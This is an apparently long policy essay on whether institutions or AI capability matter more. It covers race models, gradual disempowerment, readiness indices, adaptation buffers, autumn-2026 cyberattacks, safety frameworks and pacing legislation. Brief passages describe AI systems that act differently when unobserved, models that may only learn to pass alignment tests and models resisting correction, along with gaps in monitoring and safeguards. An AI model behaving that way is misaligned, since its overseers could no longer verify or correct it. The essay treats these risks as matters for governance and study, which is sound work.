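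But these trials can't prove that use matters more than capability. They differed in their tutors, students' ages, courses and measures of success, and in the teaching that students would otherwise have had. Extra structured practice may help most where good teaching is scarce. Each trial estimated the effect of a tutor in one setting, and none compared different ways of using the same tutor.

A better experiment would divide similar classes into four groups, using either an older or a newer model, with or without a teacher. If adding the teacher changed scores more than upgrading the model did, the institutional claim would hold for tutoring. It still might not hold for other uses, such as drug discovery, where a weak model may be useless however well a laboratory organises its work.

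### A race between two teams

Developers of a very powerful AI might not be able to undo a mistake the way a school can drop an AI tutor that lowers grades, and competition could encourage them to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem and shows how much shared objectives could help.

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

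A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. It doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Another quantity, μ, is the weight of capability in deciding who wins. The more capable team usually wins when μ is large, whatever its rival does, but a team can easily win by being reckless when μ is small.

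Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable either of them is, and both have chosen the same level of safety. Each then has a 50% chance of winning. One of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
2. In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

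The team keeps cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They are equal when

*s* = μ / (2*e*)

This level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its safety alone. If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

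The solution changes if the teams have more information. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the other team, Δ, and the winner is less safe when the race is closer. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. If the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the second team does equally well by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake.

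The following table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Weight of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
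| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity and when capability matters more in deciding who wins. It is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. However, when enmity is low and taking risks greatly improves the chance of winning, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions even when its rival is far behind.

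When nobody knows any capability, only the ratio of μ to *e* matters, so halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling the weight of capability. But if μ is only 0.1, enmity has to fall to 0.05 before two teams choose complete safety, so two companies or governments that merely dislike each other less would still take serious risks. More competitors also increase the danger in this case. With μ and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

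The model supports the institutional claim only in part, because μ does not measure how powerful the AI is. If every team became more capable by the same amount, nobody's choice would change. Relations between developers can make the difference between a roughly even chance of disaster and safety, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the AI will be powerful enough to cause a disaster. Without that assumption, there would be no reason to worry about the race.

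People seem to respond to competition roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Participants' attitudes to risk, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all helped to drive unsafe choices. Players bore the risks they took, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people who had been careful, so real developers might take even more risk than the participants did.

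Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing is rational. The case for a race usually treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this overestimates the benefits of winning and ignores how one country's race encourages its opponents to race too. If so, governments could slow down out of self-interest, without first learning to trust each other. But the teams in Armstrong's model know exactly how dangerous their choices are and still cut their precautions, so understanding the danger helps only if slowing down doesn't let a rival win.

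Governments may be unable to create the shared objectives that would help. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty, and that China can't accept inspections that would expose the parameters of its models. Xue and two other Chinese scholars also see very little room for a grand bargain between the great powers, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. Chatham House thinks lasting governance may emerge only after a crisis. So even if an agreement could have a very large effect, governments may not conclude one in time.

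### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, and not only because of more familiar checks such as elections, courts and audits. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. On this account, governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies.

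AI could remove this need without any sudden leap in capability. The process might go as follows:

1. Companies that replace workers with AI become cheaper and faster, so their competitors have to do the same.
2. Wages make up a smaller share of income. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so people would lose influence both as workers and as customers unless governments redistributed the gains.
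3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from people's work. They have less reason to fear strikes or to invest in their citizens.
4. Companies use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, because the harm they describe could happen even if every system did just what its owner wanted and none rebelled or deceived anyone. The economy could also grow throughout. In their milder scenario, people become richer but lose control over what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford.

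A similar change could affect culture. Ideologies have always needed living followers to spread them, which has limited the spread of very destructive ones. If AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, an ideology could spread even while ruining its believers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a long chip shortage could give people time to notice what was happening and change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why people who do no paid work can be politically powerful now, such as pensioners, who do well in many democracies because they vote. The likely reply is that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, so their position doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's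 work were needed.

Oil states offer a partial test because a government funded by oil depends less on taxing its citizens, much as a future government funded by AI profits might. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous services but allow little political opposition, which fits the theory. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969 and remained a strong one, which suggests that accountable institutions can survive if people build them early enough. But Norway still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government no longer needed them in those roles.

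*Gradual Disempowerment* supports the view that institutions can cause a disaster without a dramatic advance in AI. But its argument still depends on capability, because AI has to become a better substitute for people in almost every role. As it does so, it weakens the institutions meant to control it. Over several decades, institutions therefore change along with capability, and it stops making sense to ask which of the two matters more to the outcome.

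### Safe because the models are limited

The most direct evidence against the claim comes from an AI company's own safety case, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Its reasons are that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

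In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

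If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, limited capability protected people more than good governance did. The same company with the same safeguards and a much more capable model could be dangerous. However, they describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

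A company can have a sensible safety rule and sincerely believe it is following it while the software that enforces the rule isn't working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The gap was in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

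An alignment failure could defeat even well-run governance. Suppose a regulator has all the legal powers it wants, the company is honest, and the model behaves well in every test but differently once it has more freedom. The regulator would approve the model. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has only taught models to pass the alignment tests. More authority would not solve this, because nobody yet knows what the regulator should look for.

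Better institutions could help people get more evidence. Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to publish far more of theirs. Rival developers could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who would gain less from faster development could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge whether the investigators had done a good job.

The racing model suggests that teams may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Cotra mainly wants evidence about risks and safety practices, not capabilities, but the two are hard to separate because a detailed explanation of how a company controls a dangerous model is likely to reveal something about what the model can do.

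Governance may also be too slow. Sinica's *Agile Governance*, an interview with Xue, calls the growing gap between AI and regulation the "pacing problem". Chatham House cites estimates that the largest data-centre companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since inspecting something should cost much less than building it. But many regulators can't test the most advanced models independently and must rely on what developers tell them.

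Institutions can also influence how fast capability grows. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents involving misaligned models. A test that holds capability fixed leaves this out, although deciding not to build a system, or to delay it, may be the most important choice an institution can make. That choice matters much less if a less careful competitor builds the system anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have afforded to train a leading model in 2026, which makes coordination easier than it would be if all 72 could.

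### When the claim holds

Institutions are most likely to matter more than capability when many places have access to similar AI and people can correct their mistakes. A school can change how its students use an AI tutor, and a government can tax the companies that gain most from automation. In these cases, the main questions are who benefits and how well people use the AI they already have. Capability matters more for how large the benefits can be, because institutions cannot distribute a cure that neither people nor AI can discover.

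When AI could cause irreversible harm, institutions' influence depends most on when they act. They can have an enormous effect before anyone builds such a system, provided that somebody can recognise the danger, has the power to stop the work and can prevent a competitor from continuing it. Without all three, good intentions may make little difference. Once the system exists and can resist correction, its own aims may matter more than the quality of the government that approved it.

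The METR researchers' judgement about Anthropic therefore applies only to models of roughly the same capability. If models keep improving at the doubled pace that METR estimated, safeguards that were unnecessary in July 2026 could become essential before the company has time to make them reliable.

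## When is a society ready, and can readiness be measured?

A safeguard that works against this year's models may fail against next year's, so a society can only be ready for particular capabilities. This suggests another threshold, the point at which AI can do something that society can't yet handle. Using it would require measuring institutional readiness, the ability of governments, companies and other bodies to notice, decide on and respond to what AI makes possible. Several organisations already publish readiness scores, but most measure how well a country can adopt AI.

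### Scores for countries

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies as of 2023. It averages four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. IMF staff first put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

Score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Singapore scored 0.80 overall on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Denmark 0.78, the United States 0.77, China 0.63 and India 0.49, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*.

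Few of the index's roughly 30 indicators concern AI itself. They include fixed telephone lines, tariffs and the reliability of the post, which the IMF counts because good postal services need the same logistics and skilled workers that AI adoption does. The regulation dimension covers only how well the law adapts to digital business and how effective and accountable the government is in general. A country could score very well on it without having any officials who understand language models. The IMF itself describes the index as a measure of readiness to adopt AI, advises against using it to rank countries, and says that nobody yet knows what institutions an economy needs to integrate AI fully.

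The formula also makes the index unsuitable as a threshold, because it only places each country between the worst and the best. If every country were dangerously unprepared, the best country on each indicator would still score 1. A country's score can also fall just because the leader has improved.

The consultancy Oxford Insights looks more closely at governments in its *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, the latest edition on its website in late October 2026. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) use 69 indicators in six groups to assess how far each of 195 governments can use AI to benefit the public. The table shows four of the groups for selected countries.

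| Country | Overall rank | AI infrastructure | Governance | Public sector adoption | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 92 | 83 | 93 | 78 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 72 | 92 | 69 | 83 |
| China | 8 | 78 | 91 | 49 | 77 |
| Ireland | 17 | 65 | 95 | 74 | 60 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 74 | 73 | 97 | 43 |
| Kenya | 68 | 39 | 71 | 62 | 71 |

A country's overall rank doesn't show where it is strong or weak. The United States ranks first largely because of its companies, research institutions and computing power, but more than 20 countries, including Argentina and Viet Nam, score higher on governance. The United Arab Emirates has one of the highest scores for using AI in government but a low one for resilience, which covers managing AI's social and economic effects and monitoring new risks. Kenya ranks 49 places below the Emirates overall but scores 28 points higher on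 resilience.

Even the governance score may not measure what a worried citizen has in mind, because a government can score well without being answerable to the people it governs. Saudi Arabia scores 93, slightly above the United Kingdom, although Saudi citizens can't vote their government out. The score covers principles, public sector practices and the environment for regulation.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. China rose from 23rd place to 8th, but earlier editions focused more narrowly on using AI in public services. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher still, because outsiders can't see much of what its government does. They also had to replace the first version of the 2025 index because it contained incorrect scores.

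Being ready to adopt AI can make governing it harder. A country with fast internet, flexible employers and enthusiastic ministries will spread a new system quickly, along with any harm it does. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, a survey of 60 economies, found that officials' access to AI had outpaced formal guidance and that much of the use was informal "shadow AI". But a country doesn't have to be rich to govern AI. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* points to Rwanda, one of the world's poorest countries, which has an office for responsible AI and privacy laws in line with international standards.

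### A report card for companies

A few companies hold much of the ability to respond, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades them twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June on 37 indicators.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
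|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI, along with its research and its monitoring of its own systems. Unlike the IMF, the experts graded against absolute standards, so every company could fail. In principle, a government could require a minimum grade.

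It would be a weak basis for a law, though. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Some indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, for example by answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. All four are in the bottom half of the table, and their low grades may be partly due to not answering rather than to worse practices. The large differences are probably still real, since the institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek or Mistral.

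A country's score is also a poor guide to its companies. France ranked second in the world in the Oxford Insights index, with 90 for governance, but Mistral, its leading AI company, received the lowest safety grade of the nine companies.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

None of these indices measures whether a society could cope with a particular AI capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to assess this by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Most AI safety policy works on the first two stages, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues argue for more work on the last three, which they call adaptation.

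Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state.

- **Avoid:** The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments make punishment more likely. Fewer criminals try.
- **Defend:** The company trains its staff to spot false emails and gives only a few people access to sensitive files. Fewer attempts succeed.
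- **Remedy:** The company keeps misleading documents among the real ones, so a successful thief gets less of value.

Measures that reduce the number of attempted crimes, their success rate and the damage per success have effects that multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. Halving only the number of attempts reduces the damage to $50 million. Halving all three reduces it to $12.5 million, even though no single measure is especially good. This assumes that the measures work independently, which may not hold if a determined attacker tries harder after each failure.

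Adaptation also has to continue as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They define resilience as the capacity to go through this cycle. That definition is closer to institutional readiness than anything in the national indices. The cycle can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

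### The adaptation buffer

How fast the cycle must run depends on how soon a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals indefinitely, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. She thinks such efforts will fail because any fixed level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner suggests that if uranium worked the same way, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large garden, because soil contains traces of it.

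The most advanced models don't become widely available immediately. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which people know what is coming and can build defences. Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Companies and governments can delay wide release, or forecasters can recognise a dangerous capability before it arrives, which gives defenders more time to prepare.

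A society is ready for a capability if

*N* + *D* ≤ *B* + *W*

where *N* is the time it takes to notice the danger and decide what to do, *D* is the time needed to put defences in place, *B* is the buffer, and *W* is the warning that forecasters give before the capability appears. Money spent on faster decisions helps exactly as much as the same number of weeks gained by delaying a release.

Estimates of *B* come from comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model had first reached each open model's general benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, so a general score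 may overstate how dangerous open models are in a particular field.

The table below applies both gaps to four defences against AI-assisted hacking. The combined times for *N* and *D* are invented, but their order is realistic. The last two columns show how much warning defenders would need.

| Defence | *N* + *D* | Warning needed if *B* is 3 months | Warning needed if *B* is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
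| Urgent fix on well-run servers | 2 weeks | None | None |
| Same fix on most neglected servers | 5 months | 2 months | None |
| New security practices at power and water companies | 18 months | 15 months | 11.5 months |
| Replacement of old industrial control equipment | 8 years | 7 years 9 months | 7 years 5.5 months |

Some parts of a society can be ready while others are years away. Which of the two buffer estimates is right determines only whether the neglected servers will be ready in time. Even the longer buffer is far too short for the power and water companies, so they have to start work before anyone has built the model that threatens them.

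The buffer may also be shrinking. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its capabilities index, or about four months. An 8-point gap would equal 6.4 months if the leading models gained 15 points a year and 3.3 months if they gained 29, the rates METR measured at Anthropic on a similar index. So faster AI research leaves less time to prepare even if open models stay 8 points behind.

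Mozilla's own estimate, based on METR's time horizons, is that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. In that analysis, the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months and that of open models every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. METR's November measurements make this less likely, because they show the best models' horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

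All these figures hold only if attackers have to wait for an open model. Attackers may instead steal a closed model, get round its safeguards or buy access under a false name. The buffer also offers little protection against a model that acts against its own developers, because that danger begins inside the company that built it. Toner does not claim that adaptation would work in that case, and is pessimistic about adapting even to misuse if several new threats arrive within a few years.

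### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to TNW's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early and that many feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

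In one respect the buffer worked as Toner hoped, because defenders had access to the best models and used them to find the flaws first. But once news of the flaws leaked, the months by which open models lagged closed ones mattered much less than the hours or days between a leak and an attack. Anyone who knew where to look needed less skill to exploit the flaws than the researchers had needed to find them.

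Five quiet days are also weak evidence that the web as a whole was ready. The BBC has staff who can respond in the middle of the night, while many small sites run on software that nobody has updated for years. A more direct measure of readiness would be how long it took for half, and then 95%, of vulnerable servers to get the fix. Researchers can measure this for some flaws by scanning the internet. The result could be compared directly with the buffer, unlike a country's number of telephone lines.

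The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

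Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least a sevenfold increase in the daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

If the British agency is right, the defences most victims needed had existed for years, but the organisations hadn't put them in place. The large term in the formula was *N*, the time it takes to decide. A longer buffer would have done little for an organisation that had already ignored the advice for a decade, and it might even have encouraged more delay. However, the agency could only assess attacks it knew about, and the most skilful ones may have gone unnoticed.

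### Safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks, with their if-then commitments, come closest to using readiness as a threshold. Under these frameworks, a company may release a model above a capability threshold if the required safeguards work, and may release one below it without them. Release therefore depends on both capability and safeguards. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it tightened security and added filters against such requests.

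Unlike a fixed capability limit, this arrangement gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards, because they can then sell more capable models sooner. Its weakness is that the company decides where the threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough.

The companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models, and Anthropic has committed to outside audits. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute's reviewers call this a "moving goalpost". The institute quotes one reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell,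 as saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

There is a serious argument for conditional pledges, in which a company promises to stop only if its competitors also stop. If one careful company stops alone, careless ones may build the dangerous system first, and the pause will have achieved little. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this worry. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. A conditional pledge is an offer to negotiate, and the public can't rely on it as a safeguard.

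A company may have good reason to revise its framework. Companies wrote the first ones with little knowledge of what models would be able to do, and a threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A company that changes a threshold long before any model is near it, and lets outsiders examine the reasons, deserves more trust than one that changes it as a profitable model gets close.

The institute wants companies to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones, which would be harder to change quietly. It also found problems in how companies make decisions, which measurable thresholds wouldn't solve. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives, and xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

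### Who answers to whom

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework faced mainly embarrassment. American states have begun to change this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes those in Illinois, the first state to require annual independent audits. The federal government has relied on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the accord's deadlines.

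| Measure | What large developers must do, or have agreed to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits begin in 2028 |
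| White House Accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |
| White House Accord | Minimum standards for internal controls | By 31 January 2027 |

Six companies agreed to the Accord's deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready, so the auditors may start work without knowing exactly what to check. Auditors who depend on the audited company for their fees also have a reason to be lenient, as banks' accountants were before the financial crisis of 2008. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks the president's displeasure, whereas a state can punish a company that breaks its law.

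The state laws make companies answerable for what they publish and report, but they let each company decide much of what its framework contains, so a company can still choose a lenient threshold. The penalties are small for the largest developers. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about that much every eight minutes. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the risk of stricter laws may worry executives more than the fines do.

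The reporting deadlines matter because other organisations can't defend themselves against a threat they haven't heard about. Attackers were breaking into decoy PHP servers within five days of the fixes. In an equally fast AI incident, a report that took the full 15 days could reach California's officials after most of the damage was done, while New York's 72 hours would leave some time to act. Early reports will contain more mistakes, but a regulator can accept a short first notice and ask for a full explanation later.

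These measures cover the developer's own conduct, and none requires anyone to show that hospitals, power companies or governments are ready for a new model before its release. Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Most of the measures in one, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect after 18 months, about six times as long as Raschka's estimate of the open-weight gap.

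### Buying time

When defences take longer to build than the buffer allows, a society can either speed them up or slow AI down. The US government tried slowing AI on a small scale in 2026. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. A related model, Mythos, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and could do so for as little as $50 a run. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before releasing it to the public on 9 July. Limited release is one of the most direct ways to lengthen the buffer, because it gives defenders a head start with the same model that attackers will want.

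Other proposals would slow development itself. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. He proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

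The wait would do most to slow an intelligence explosion, because it would set a minimum time between generations of models. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Evaluators could use that time to look for signs of misalignment. Their methods are unsettled, so they might not find any in 90 days, but they would have a better chance than with no wait.

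The wait would do less for the adaptation buffer, and could even shorten it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models. If the leaders waited 90 days while developers of open models carried on, almost the entire lead would disappear, and the next dangerous capability might become available to everyone soon after it first appeared. The lead would shrink less if open developers depend on copying the leaders, because the wait would then delay them too. The risk that others would catch up during a wait is one reason the employees' letter asks for an international effort.

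David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. In a September Associated Press article, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke also asks what the companies might gain from their warnings. Such rules could help Anthropic, because a large company can pay for evaluators and assessments more easily than a small one, and a delay that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position.

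The charge is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad, because a rule can benefit a company and the public at once. A law that exempts small developers, lets officials choose the evaluators and gives outsiders access to the evidence would be much harder to capture than one that relies on a company's own reports. The wait would also most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Support from Anthropic's rivals is some evidence in the plan's favor too. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed the call for a slowdown in September, though they may share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

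Vagueness may be a bigger problem than self-interest. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. Legislators can at least debate Amodei's figure of 60 to 90 days.

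Kapoor, Narayanan and others who see AI as a normal technology worry more about the drawbacks of such powers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI creates risks of misuse but points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation. That effort was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equally good physical bottleneck once someone has published a model's parameters. The argument is strongest against permanent limits on who may have a capability, and weaker against a short delay at a handful of companies whose enormous data centres inspectors could find fairly easily.

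### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that society should prepare early because AI that can do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, so that the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

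Institutions wouldn't speed up as much as technology. The European Union took about three years and four months to bring the AI Act from proposal into force. If technology advanced ten times faster, a similar law would take effect after 33 years' worth of change at the usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a decade of such rapid change to bring many problems, including new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, disputes over resources in space, and questions about what people owe to digital minds. Making AI do what its developers want would not settle any of these, since a dictator could have a perfectly obedient AI.

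MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to wait for better AI to solve some of the problems. But others will arrive before AI is good enough to help, or before anyone trusts it enough to take its advice. Some are also easier to deal with early. For example, countries may agree on how to share resources in space while nobody knows who will be able to reach them, but they are much less likely to agree once one country can take everything.

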